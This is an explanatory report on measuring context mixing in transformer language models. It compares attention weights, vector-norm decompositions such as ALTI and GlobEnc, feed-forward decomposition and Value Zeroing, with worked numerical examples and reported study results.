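# Combining token interactions across layers to explain how language models mix context

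## What context mixing is and why single layers do not explain a prediction

Context mixing is how a language model combines information from different words of a text when it computes a prediction. For example, after "The key to the cabinets", a model should prefer "is" to "are" as the next word, because the verb agrees with "key", four words back, and not with "cabinets", the plural noun right before it. If the model does prefer "is", we can ask which of the five words it used.

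A model's output alone does not show which words it used to choose a verb. Sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinets" have been used to test language models since at least *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), which studied recurrent networks, the dominant type of model before transformers. A network trained only to predict the next word got the verb's number (singular or plural) wrong in 6.78% of cases, against 0.83% for a network trained directly on the task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed transformers from the open Pythia family through their training. By the end, the billion-parameter model handled both the singular and the plural version correctly in 94.8% of sentence pairs. Very early in training, however, the models favored singular verbs whatever the subject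 was. A model at that stage gets "The key to the cabinets" right without using "key", and one has to look inside the model to distinguish it from a model that does use the subject.

### One layer of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a learned vector for each token and revises these vectors in a series of layers. The vector for position $i$ after layer $l$ is called that position's representation and is written $x_i^l$, with $x_i^0$ for the starting vector. The billion-parameter Pythia model has 16 layers, and each representation is a list of 2,048 numbers.

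Information moves between positions only through attention heads, and each layer has several working in parallel. A head multiplies each representation by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. For position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each of these vectors. A softmax then converts the results into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one over $j$. The head sums the value vectors, weighted by $a_{ij}$, and another matrix maps the sum back to the size of a representation. When $a_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that position $i$ attends to position $j$.

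A residual connection adds the input of each block to its output, so that every position keeps much of what it held. Layer normalization (LN) recentres a vector and rescales it to a standard size. The feed-forward block (FFN) multiplies a representation by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. It treats each position separately, so it cannot bring in other tokens, but it can strengthen or suppress what attention has brought in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the equations for these steps. With the normalization written in, a whole layer with $H$ heads is

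$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(m_i^{l})\big), \qquad m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{l-1})\,W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$, and $m_i^l$ is the representation halfway through the layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the representation at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

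The condition $j \le i$ makes this a decoder model, like GPT-2 and Pythia, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The representation at "key" therefore cannot contain information about "cabinets", which comes later in the example. In an encoder model such as BERT, the sum runs over all positions, so the representation at "key" can contain information about "cabinets" from the first layer onwards. BERT also normalizes after each residual addition, whereas the equation above normalizes before each block.

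### From layer scores to input tokens

A layer interaction matrix is a table for one layer whose entry $(i, j)$ scores how much position $j$ affects position $i$. The easiest way to fill it is to average the attention weights over heads. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) criticises that choice because the weights leave out the size of the value vectors, the residual connection and the feed-forward block. The next two sections describe better ways to fill the table.

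A whole-model attribution scores how much each input token affects a final representation or a prediction across all layers. For a single prediction, this gives one number per input position. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) adds that the number has a sign if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. The number also depends on what the token is compared with. Replacing "key" with "keys" should change the verb, but replacing it with "door" should not, so the importance of "key" depends on the replacement. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this sort, and that a score means little unless its user knows them.

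A single layer's matrix, even the last layer's, does not give a reliable attribution for the whole model. A toy decoder with two layers and one head per layer shows why. Its input is "key to cabinets", its heads copy representations unchanged, and it has no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward blocks. Zeros stand for negligible weights.

| | key | to | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, weights at "to" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
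| Layer 1, weights at "cabinets" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, weights at "cabinets" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both layers, share of each input token at "cabinets" | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The model predicts the verb from the position of "cabinets", which does not attend to "key" in either layer. Yet "key" supplies 72% of the final vector. After layer 1, the position of "to" holds a mixture that is 80% "key". In layer 2, "cabinets" draws 90% of its new representation from that mixture, so the share from "key" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Someone who looked only at layer 2 would conclude that the model relied on "to". Attention rollout, covered in its own section, adds up products of weights in this way. The result is only as accurate as the toy example's simplifications. One of these is frozen attention, which treats the weights as constants, although in a real model they depend on the tokens.

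Real models mix context in the same way. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of agreement in Google's Gemma models, reports that words between the subject and the verb, such as "that" and "embarrassed", take in information from the subject at middle layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers. For every representation, they computed how strongly a small change in each input token would change it, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. The token at the representation's own position had a median share of 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions. A diagram that labels a line at layer 10 as attention between two words is therefore wrong, because the line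 connects representations that already mix information from many tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights in single layers match each token's effect on a prediction. They trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer, which this report calls the blank-out score. They compared these scores with the attention weights at the position from which the model's answer is read. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, where each position still holds a single token, and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the five layers above. Mixing is probably the main reason for the drop, but the weights above layer 3 were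 also nearly uniform, which leaves little difference between tokens to rank. The correlations varied widely from sentence to sentence.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already begun debating attention weights in simpler models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, on tasks such as judging film reviews. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output when the word was left out. Agreement was weak. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Very often the prediction hardly changed. For one negative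 review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was". When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that encodes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that context mixing was a problem even with only one attention layer, because the recurrent states already held information from the whole text while the heat map showed each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

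Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its weights with trained parameters, so setting weights by hand for each text does not show that any model would produce them. They trained complete models that matched the original predictions with different weights, though the weights could not differ as much as the earlier search had suggested. They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points to see how much its weights vary anyway. When they forced all weights to be equal, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, so that task cannot show whether attention explains anything. Finally, they used various weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. On medical records for diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with those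 of the imitating model and 0.404 with equal weights, so the trained weights captured something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can give a plausible explanation, which is one that looks reasonable to a person. But different weights can produce the same predictions, which counts against attention's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model relied on.

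Brunner and colleagues proved that attention weights in transformers are not unique. Each head in BERT has value vectors with 64 entries. When a text is longer than about 65 tokens, there are generally infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to one and give exactly the same output. In a text of 100 tokens, the weights at one position can shift in at least 35 independent directions without changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here as well, since the model computes only one of these sets. Even so, part of any pattern in the weights may not affect the layer's output.

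### What a representation contains, what affected it and what affected the prediction

Saying that a model "used" the word "key" can mean that some representation contains information about the word, that the word affected a representation, or that it affected the prediction. A small change to the toy model shows how these can differ. Suppose each vector has one entry for grammatical number and one for topic, and layer 2 copies only the topic. After layer 1, the representation at "to" contains the number of "key". After layer 2, "key" still supplies 72% of the topic entry at "cabinets", but the number of the verb cannot depend on "key".

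Researchers study the contents of a representation with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property of the text from that representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up "leftover" information that no later step uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports what looks like such a case: on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its last layer identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. Contents and effects also differ in Brunner and colleagues' BERT data. By the last layer, a token accounts for about a tenth of the sensitivity at its own position, yet a linear map and a search for the nearest input vector in the sentence identified the token 93% of the time.

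One check is to delete the information a probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this to a 2021 method called amnesic probing, which showed that a probe's success does not necessarily indicate how important the information is for the task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran the check on models small enough to understand fully, with two layers and one head, trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the representations, but on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it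 by about one. In a subject–verb version of the task, blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

In larger models, a link that looks just as important may matter much less. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied the four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that are known to attend from verbs to their subjects. They forced these heads to attend only to the other noun, such as "window" in "The woman by the window is". They then scored whether the model favoured a continuation that suits the woman ("amused") or the window ("dusty"), where 1 matches a sentence about the woman alone and 0 matches one about the window alone. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. This drop was not reliably larger than the drop from redirecting four random heads, though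 a second measure, over the whole vocabulary, did show a difference.

Timkey and Linzen chose heads by where they attend, whereas Yao and colleagues chose them by how the verb changed when a head's output was replaced. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, one head out of 128 carries most of the subject's number to the final position. Replacing its output with an average removed 67% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing it with the head's output from the plural version of the sentence moved the preference 68% of the way to its value for the plural sentence. These findings are compatible with Timkey and Linzen's, since the models differ and a verb's number is a narrower question than which noun a sentence is about. But on this evidence, a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

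## Measuring a token's share of a layer's output

The output of an attention head is a sum of vectors, one from each position the head attends to. One way to score a position's effect is by its share of that sum. If there are two vectors pointing the same way, with lengths 3 and 1, the longer one supplies 75% of the sum. In practice, the vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so a position's share depends on the rule used to compare them. It also depends on how many of the layer's steps the calculation includes.

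### From attention weights to vector lengths

An attention weight says how much a head multiplies a vector by, but not how long the vector was to begin with. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure both together. They write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant vector, and score position $j$ by the Euclidean length $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on a token whose transformed vector $f(x_j)$ has length 0.1, and 10% on a token whose vector has length 2. The products are 0.09 and 0.2, so the token with a tenth of the attention supplies 69% of the total length. For a block with several heads, one adds up the vectors that all heads take from position $j$ before measuring the length. Heads that push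 in opposite directions then cancel, which an average of attention weights would miss.

The correction matters because weights and lengths are related. BERT places a separator token after each text it reads, and earlier researchers had found that its heads put very large weights on this token, although changing those weights hardly affects the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base, the 12-layer version, on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A head that attends to the separator therefore adds very little to the output. This is probably why the weight is placed there, since the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one and the head cannot make them all small. Common words also had shorter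 vectors than rare ones (the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75), but their attention weights barely varied with frequency.

They then tested the score on word alignment, where the correct answers are known. In a translation model, attention from the English side to the German side should give some indication of which German word each English word translates. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared these pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths, averaged over five training runs. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. This is decent evidence that lengths are less noisy than weights, though a score that matches correct alignments is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model's computation.

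Brunner and colleagues proved that, for long texts, different sets of attention weights can give the same output. Measuring vector lengths does not remove this ambiguity, because each set would divide the output into different vectors with different lengths. The score describes the division that the model computed.

### Including the residual connection and normalization

The scores so far cover only attention. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the whole attention block, which also includes the residual connection and layer normalization. Masked language models are encoders, such as BERT, that learn by filling in hidden words.

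In BERT the block computes $\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(y)$, where $y$ is the sum of the attention output and $x_i$. Write $y_j$ for the part of this sum that comes from position $j$:

$$y_j = \sum_h a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j) \;\text{ for } j \neq i, \qquad y_i = \sum_h a_{ii}^h f^h(x_i) + x_i$$

A position's own part thus has two sources, the attention it pays to itself and the residual connection. The remaining difficulty is the normalization, which is

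$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each part can have its own mean subtracted. The standard deviation does not split up in this way. But it is a single number, and once the model has computed it for the whole sum, one can divide every part by it. This gives

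$$\tilde{x}_i = \beta + \sum_j t_j, \qquad t_j = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

and the score for position $j$ is $\|t_j\|$.

Multiplying by $\gamma$ during normalization can change a position's share. For example, let the position's own part be (1, −1, 0, 0) and let the context's part, which comes from all other positions, be (0, 0, 1, −1). The two parts have the same length, so each has a 50% share. Their sum, (1, −1, 1, −1), already has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so only $\gamma$ changes it. If $\gamma$ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the context's part becomes half as long and its share falls to 33%. Division by $s(y)$ cannot change the shares because it rescales all parts equally.

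For a given input, the parts and $\beta$ add up exactly to the model's output. The weights $a_{ij}$ and the standard deviation $s(y)$ depend on every token in the text, so changing one token would change all the parts, and $t_j$ does not tell us what the output would have been without token $j$. There is also some choice in how to treat constants. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the vector $\beta$, which belongs to no position. The constant $b_V$ is part of $f$, so every position receives some of it in proportion to its weight, even though the total is the same wherever the head attends.

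Decoders like GPT-2 normalize before attention, so the representation halfway through the layer is a plain sum and this part of the derivation is unnecessary.

### How much of the output comes from other positions

With the parts in hand, Kobayashi and colleagues define the mixing ratio at position $i$ as

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} t_j\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} t_j\big\| + \|t_i\|}$$

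A ratio of 0 means the block only passed on the position's own representation, and 1 means its output came entirely from other positions. The formula adds the other positions' contributions before measuring the length of their sum, so contributions that point in opposite directions partly cancel and lower the ratio.

They computed the ratio for 32 encoder models, consisting of BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and two sizes of the related model RoBERTa. The texts came from Wikipedia, film reviews, news and a collection of sentence pairs. For comparison, they also computed it in cruder ways. The table gives averages on the Wikipedia passages, in percent.

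| What the ratio is based on | BERT-base (12 layers) | BERT-large (24 layers) | BERT-tiny (2 layers) | RoBERTa-base (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, residual counted as half | 48.6 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Vector lengths, attention and residual | 22.3 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 19.6 |
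| Vector lengths, whole attention block | 18.8 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 16.2 |

About 97.1% of a representation in BERT-base is new after each layer when measured by attention weights. The share is 18.8% by the full decomposition, which means that more than four fifths of the representation is carried over. The 48.6% figure is half of 97.1% because it rests on the assumption, which Abnar and Zuidema made for attention rollout, that attention and the residual connection count equally. It therefore doesn't measure the residual connection's contribution. The 18.8% result was similar on the other three text collections (18.3% to 18.6%) and across the 25 retrained copies (17.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4), but single positions ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

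Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the attention output is so much shorter than the vector it is added to. The first is that the transformation $f$ tends to shrink vectors. Under the rough assumptions that all heads attend alike and that inputs are random, it multiplies their length by about 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but by 1.86 in BERT-tiny, which mixes more. The second is that attention puts much of its weight on tokens with short vectors, such as the separator. Shrinking by $f$ cannot fully explain the short output, since the same calculation gives 1.30 for RoBERTa-base, whose mixing ratio is lower than that of BERT-base. Averaging probably also shortens the output, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when a head adds them.

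The ratio is higher in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, positions where the word is hidden have ratios of 19% to 30%, compared with an overall average of 15% to 20%. This makes some sense, because a hidden word's position holds no information about the word, so the model has to get it from the context. The ratio was also higher for common words than for rare ones in BERT-base and BERT-large, but this difference vanished or reversed in the smaller models.

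Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that low mixing ratios explain why, in other studies, replacing a head's attention pattern with a uniform one often reduced accuracy very little. This may be true for many heads, but a small share of the length does not imply a small effect on the prediction, because later steps may depend heavily on one direction and not on the others. The single Pythia head that carries most of the subject's number to the final position is a likely example. Nobody measured its share of the length, but one head out of eight in one layer is unlikely to supply most of a representation.

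*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* raises a different objection, that the residual connection dominates the ratio but does not carry the original token. By layer 10, the vector that a position "keeps" contains context from nine earlier layers, and the ratio counts all of it as the position's own. The paper therefore rejects the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves tokens instead of mixing them.

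The objection is correct about what the ratio means. If every layer kept 81.2% of a position's vector and shares multiplied from layer to layer, only 0.812¹² ≈ 8% would have stayed at the same position after 12 layers. A low ratio in each layer is therefore compatible with heavy mixing over the whole model. Brunner and colleagues' sensitivity measure gave a similar 10.7% at layer 12. The agreement is partly luck, because after one layer the calculation gives 81% and the sensitivity measure gives 30.6%. Vector lengths and sensitivities measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other layer by layer.

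### Closeness to the output instead of length

A long vector can contribute little to a sum if other vectors cancel it, so length alone is not a reliable measure of contribution. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) keeps the decomposition of the attention block but replaces length with a measure of how close each vector is to the output. The method is called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions).

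ALTI does not use Euclidean length to measure a part's contribution, for two reasons. First, the representations in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, so that two picked at random have a cosine similarity close to 1, while the parts $t_j$ point in much more varied directions, nearly at random in the early layers. Two parts of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how far they move the output towards its final value. Second, a few entries in these vectors are far larger than the rest, and because Euclidean length squares every entry, those few can almost entirely determine the score. ALTI therefore uses the L1 norm, $\|\cdot\|_1$, which adds up the absolute values of the entries.

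The score for position $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - t_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - t_k\|_1\big)}$$

The second term in the numerator is the distance from the part to the output. A part that equals the output gets the highest possible value. A part gets zero if it is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is. Dividing by the total makes the scores at each position sum to one.

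Each entry of $t_j$ affects the numerator separately. An entry adds its full magnitude if it has the same sign as the output's entry and is no larger in magnitude, and subtracts its full magnitude if it has the opposite sign. If it has the same sign but is larger, it adds less the further it exceeds the output's entry, and starts to subtract beyond twice that entry. The numerator is therefore roughly the amount by which $t_j$ agrees with the output minus the amount by which it disagrees.

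For example, an output of (3, 0) can be the sum of two parts, (3, 1) and (0, −1). Their Euclidean lengths are √10 ≈ 3.16 and 1, which gives shares of 76% and 24%. ALTI uses the L1 norm, which is 3 for the output. The part (3, 1) is at L1 distance 1 from the output, so its numerator is 3 − 1 = 2. The part (0, −1) is at distance 3 + 1 = 4, so its numerator would be 3 − 4 = −1, which the formula replaces with 0. ALTI therefore gives 100% to (3, 1) and 0% to (0, −1).

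Which answer is better depends on what "contributing" means. The final vector, (3, 0), has no component in the direction of (0, −1), so in that sense a share of zero is right. But without that part the output would have been (3, 1), so the part did affect the output by removing something. ALTI gives the same score to a token that cancels another token's contribution and to a token that adds nothing, so a heat map of ALTI scores would leave both blank.

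The method fails if the cancelled part is larger, as when the same output (3, 0) is the sum of (3, 3) and (0, −3).

| Part | Euclidean length | Share by length | L1 distance to (3, 0) | ALTI numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 59% | 3 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 3.00 | 41% | 6 | 0 (from −3) |

The part (3, 3) matches the output in the first entry but differs from it by just as much in the second. Both numerators are therefore zero, so the denominator is zero and the shares are undefined. This should be rare in BERT because a position's own part usually dominates the output, as the mixing ratios show, and is then closer to the output than the zero vector is. A milder version of the problem is likely to be common. Context tokens whose parts partly cancel can get a share of zero even though those parts are long vectors, and the remaining tokens then divide up their share.

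Length ignores direction, so these examples do not show that it is the better rule. It gives 41% to a vector that only cancels, and would give the same 41% if that vector were reversed to (0, 3) and reinforced the output. ALTI did better than length in tests, described in a later section, where researchers delete the highest-scoring tokens.

### Bringing in the feed-forward block

The measures so far leave out the second half of the layer, which consists of the feed-forward block and the second residual connection and normalization. This is a serious gap because the feed-forward block holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters and can change the relative contributions of the tokens that attention has mixed.

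Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, took a partial step. They pass each part $t_j$ through the second residual connection and the second normalization, and leave out the output of the feed-forward block, because its nonlinear function does not split into parts. For a single layer, the GlobEnc score is the length of

$$\frac{t_j - m(t_j)}{s_2} \odot \gamma_2$$

where $\gamma_2$ is the second normalization's learned vector and $s_2$ is the standard deviation of the full vector that enters it, feed-forward output included. Modarressi and colleagues note that the feed-forward block keeps some influence through $s_2$. That influence is very limited, since $s_2$ is the same for every $j$. It makes all scores at one position larger or smaller together and cannot change how they divide among the tokens.

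The second normalization also matters because it can offset the first. In BERT, a few entries of $\gamma$ are extreme, and Modarressi and colleagues found that at these extremes, where one normalization shrinks an entry, the other tends to enlarge it. In the example above, the first normalization halved the context's two entries and cut its share from 50% to 33%. If the second one doubles the same entries, the share returns to 50%. Stopping after the first normalization is then less accurate than leaving out both. When they combined the layers and compared the result with a gradient-based measure on film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.73 without normalization, −0.21 with only the first and 0.77 with both. This also casts some doubt on the last row of the mixing-ratio table, because the drop from 22.3% to 18.8% comes from the first normalization alone.

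Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference. The two results are probably compatible, because the extreme entries of $\gamma$ affect Euclidean length, which GlobEnc uses, more strongly than L1 distance, which Ferrando and colleagues chose partly because of such entries.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, went further and divided up the nonlinear step. Each of the feed-forward block's thousands of hidden units receives a number $u$ and outputs $g(u)$, where $g$ is a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number $u$ is a sum of parts $u_j$ from the different positions (plus a constant, ignored here), but $g(u)$ is not the sum of the $g(u_j)$. For example, if the parts are 2 and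 −1, ReLU gives $g(1) = 1$, whereas $g(2) + g(-1) = 2$.

To get parts that do add up, Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. It starts from a baseline, here zero, moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up each input's effect along the way. Because $g$ depends only on the sum of the parts, and $g(0) = 0$, the integral has a simple solution when $u$ is not zero:

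$$\text{part of } g(u) \text{ due to position } j \;=\; u_j \int_0^1 g'(\alpha u)\, d\alpha \;=\; u_j\,\frac{g(u)}{u}$$

Each hidden unit multiplies all its parts by the same factor, so the proportions between tokens within a unit never change. If the parts are 2 and −1, for example, the factor is 1, and the parts stay the same and add up to the unit's output of 1. The factor can differ between units, however, so a token's share of the layer's output falls if its contribution is concentrated in units that switch off.

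After this step, every other operation in the layer splits as before. The second residual connection adds back the attention block's output, which contains parts from all positions, so each position's part must be added back. The formula in the paper's appendix adds back only the part from position $i$, so the parts no longer sum to the layer's output. If the code followed that formula, the measured effect of the residual connection would be wrong.

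Kobayashi and colleagues tested 11 encoders and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They computed token-to-token scores before and after each step and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The change from the feed-forward network averaged 0.21 across layers in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The token pairs this network strengthened most were often parts of the same word or expression. In GPT-2's third layer, for example, it amplified the effect of "rather" on "than" in "She loves math rather than engaging in". One of the researchers categorized 50 pairs per layer by hand, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

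The residual connection and normalization that follow the feed-forward network undo much of the change it makes. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection adds back is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, and the normalization then shrinks the entries in which that output is largest. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers do redundant work. But when they ignored the 1% of entries that the normalization shrinks most, the average change due to the feed-forward network dropped to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2. Ferrando and colleagues had warned that a few large entries can dominate Euclidean length, so much of the apparent effect, and its apparent cancellation, may come from using length as the measure.

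### What a nonlinear step does to a share

Up to the feed-forward block, there is one obvious way to write the output as a sum of parts, and the dispute is about how to compare them. After a nonlinear step, there is no longer an obvious sum. In the earlier example of a hidden unit with parts 2 and −1, the effect of each part depends on which is added first. If 2 is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and −1 then lowers it to 1. If −1 is added first, it has no effect, and 2 then raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value, a standard rule that averages over both orders, gives 1.5 and −0.5, while integrated gradients gives 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to the correct output of 1, so requiring the parts to add up doesn't determine which pair is right.

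The differences become more serious when a unit switches off. With parts 2 and −3, the unit receives −1 and outputs 0, and integrated gradients assigns zero to both parts. Yet without the second token, the output would be 2. Dividing up the remaining output doesn't account for a token that matters because it suppresses a unit. DecompX, which traces contributions all the way to a prediction, replaces the nonlinear function with a linear approximation, so the question of how to count suppression arises there too. Value Zeroing, covered in the next section, avoids this question by removing a position's value vectors and running the layer again.

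Some applications nevertheless treat shares as if they predicted the effect of removal. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts for large models by deleting the tokens with the lowest scores, computed with GlobEnc or DecompX on a 110-million-parameter BERT model. Its argument that this is safe assumes that the harm from deleting any single token is at most some constant times its score. This assumption can fail, as it does for the unit with parts 2 and −3, because no constant is large enough when the score is zero and the harm is not. The scores also describe what BERT drew on, but a different model reads the shortened prompt. With Llama-3 70B and GlobEnc scores, deleting a fifth of the tokens lowered accuracy on text classification only from 0.953 to 0.948, but it lowered the success rate on mathematical reasoning from 0.919 to 0.669. Raiyan and colleagues attribute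 the loss to interactions between the deleted tokens, which scores for single tokens do not capture.

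## Measuring what changes when a token is removed or altered

To measure a token's effect on a layer's output, one can change the token's contribution, rerun the computation and see how far the output moves. A large change, such as setting the contribution to zero, gives a removal effect, which is how much the output would differ without the token. A tiny change gives a sensitivity, or gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of change in the input.

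Share, removal effect and sensitivity can all disagree, even for a single hidden unit. Suppose a unit adds the parts it receives from two tokens and outputs the sum, except that it outputs 0 when the sum is negative and 1 when it is above 1. The shares below come from integrated gradients, which the previous section applied to the feed-forward block.

| Parts from the two tokens | Output | Shares | Change if each part is removed | Sensitivity to each part |
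|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.51 | 98% and 2% | 0.5 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 and 0.5 | 1 | 86% and 14% | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 60% and 40% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 and −3 | 0 | none | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

With parts of 3 and 0.5, the unit is saturated because its input is so far above the limit that small changes have no effect. Both sensitivities are zero, although removing the larger part would halve the output. With 0.5 and 0.01, the sensitivities are equal, although removing the larger part changes the output 50 times as much as removing the smaller one. Removal can also miss a part's contribution, as it does with 3 and 2. Either part is enough to reach the limit, so removing one changes nothing, while removing both would take the output from 1 to 0. A token can therefore supply 60% of a sum even though removing it leaves the output unchanged. The last row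 shows the reverse, a case of suppression like the one in the previous section.

### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced a removal measure for single layers called Value Zeroing. To score the effect of token $j$, one first runs the layer normally and stores its outputs. One then sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head and recomputes the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, the normalizations and the feed-forward block. The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights do not change. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs at position $i$:

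$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(x_i^{l},\; x_i^{l,\neg j}\big)$$

where $x_i^{l,\neg j}$ is the output with token $j$ zeroed. Repeating this for every token fills the layer interaction matrix, at the cost of one extra run of the layer per token. In the paper's tests, the scores at each position are rescaled to sum to one.

Cosine distance measures how far a vector turns and ignores changes in its length. Suppose the residual connection carries (2, 0) and a head adds (0, 1) from token A and (2, 0) from token B, with no normalization or feed-forward block. The output is (4, 1). Without A it would be (4, 0), at a distance of 0.030, and without B it would be (2, 1), at a distance of 0.024. B's contribution is twice as long as A's, but it mostly stretches the vector, so A gets the higher score. Ignoring length is often reasonable because the next normalization rescales the vector. Euclidean distance and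 a distance based on ranks showed the same pattern in the paper's results.

The paper rejects the seemingly simpler method of deleting the token's whole representation from the layer's input, because deletion also changes the queries and keys, and with them the attention weights being studied. For example, suppose that in "A great film, I loved it" a head gives a weight of 0.6 to "great", 0.3 to "loved" and 0.1 to the other words combined. If the two positive words have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0, the head outputs 0.9. If "great" is deleted, the softmax spreads its weight over the remaining words, so the weight on "loved" rises to 0.75 and the output falls only to 0.75. If only the value of "great" is set to zero, the output falls to 0.3.

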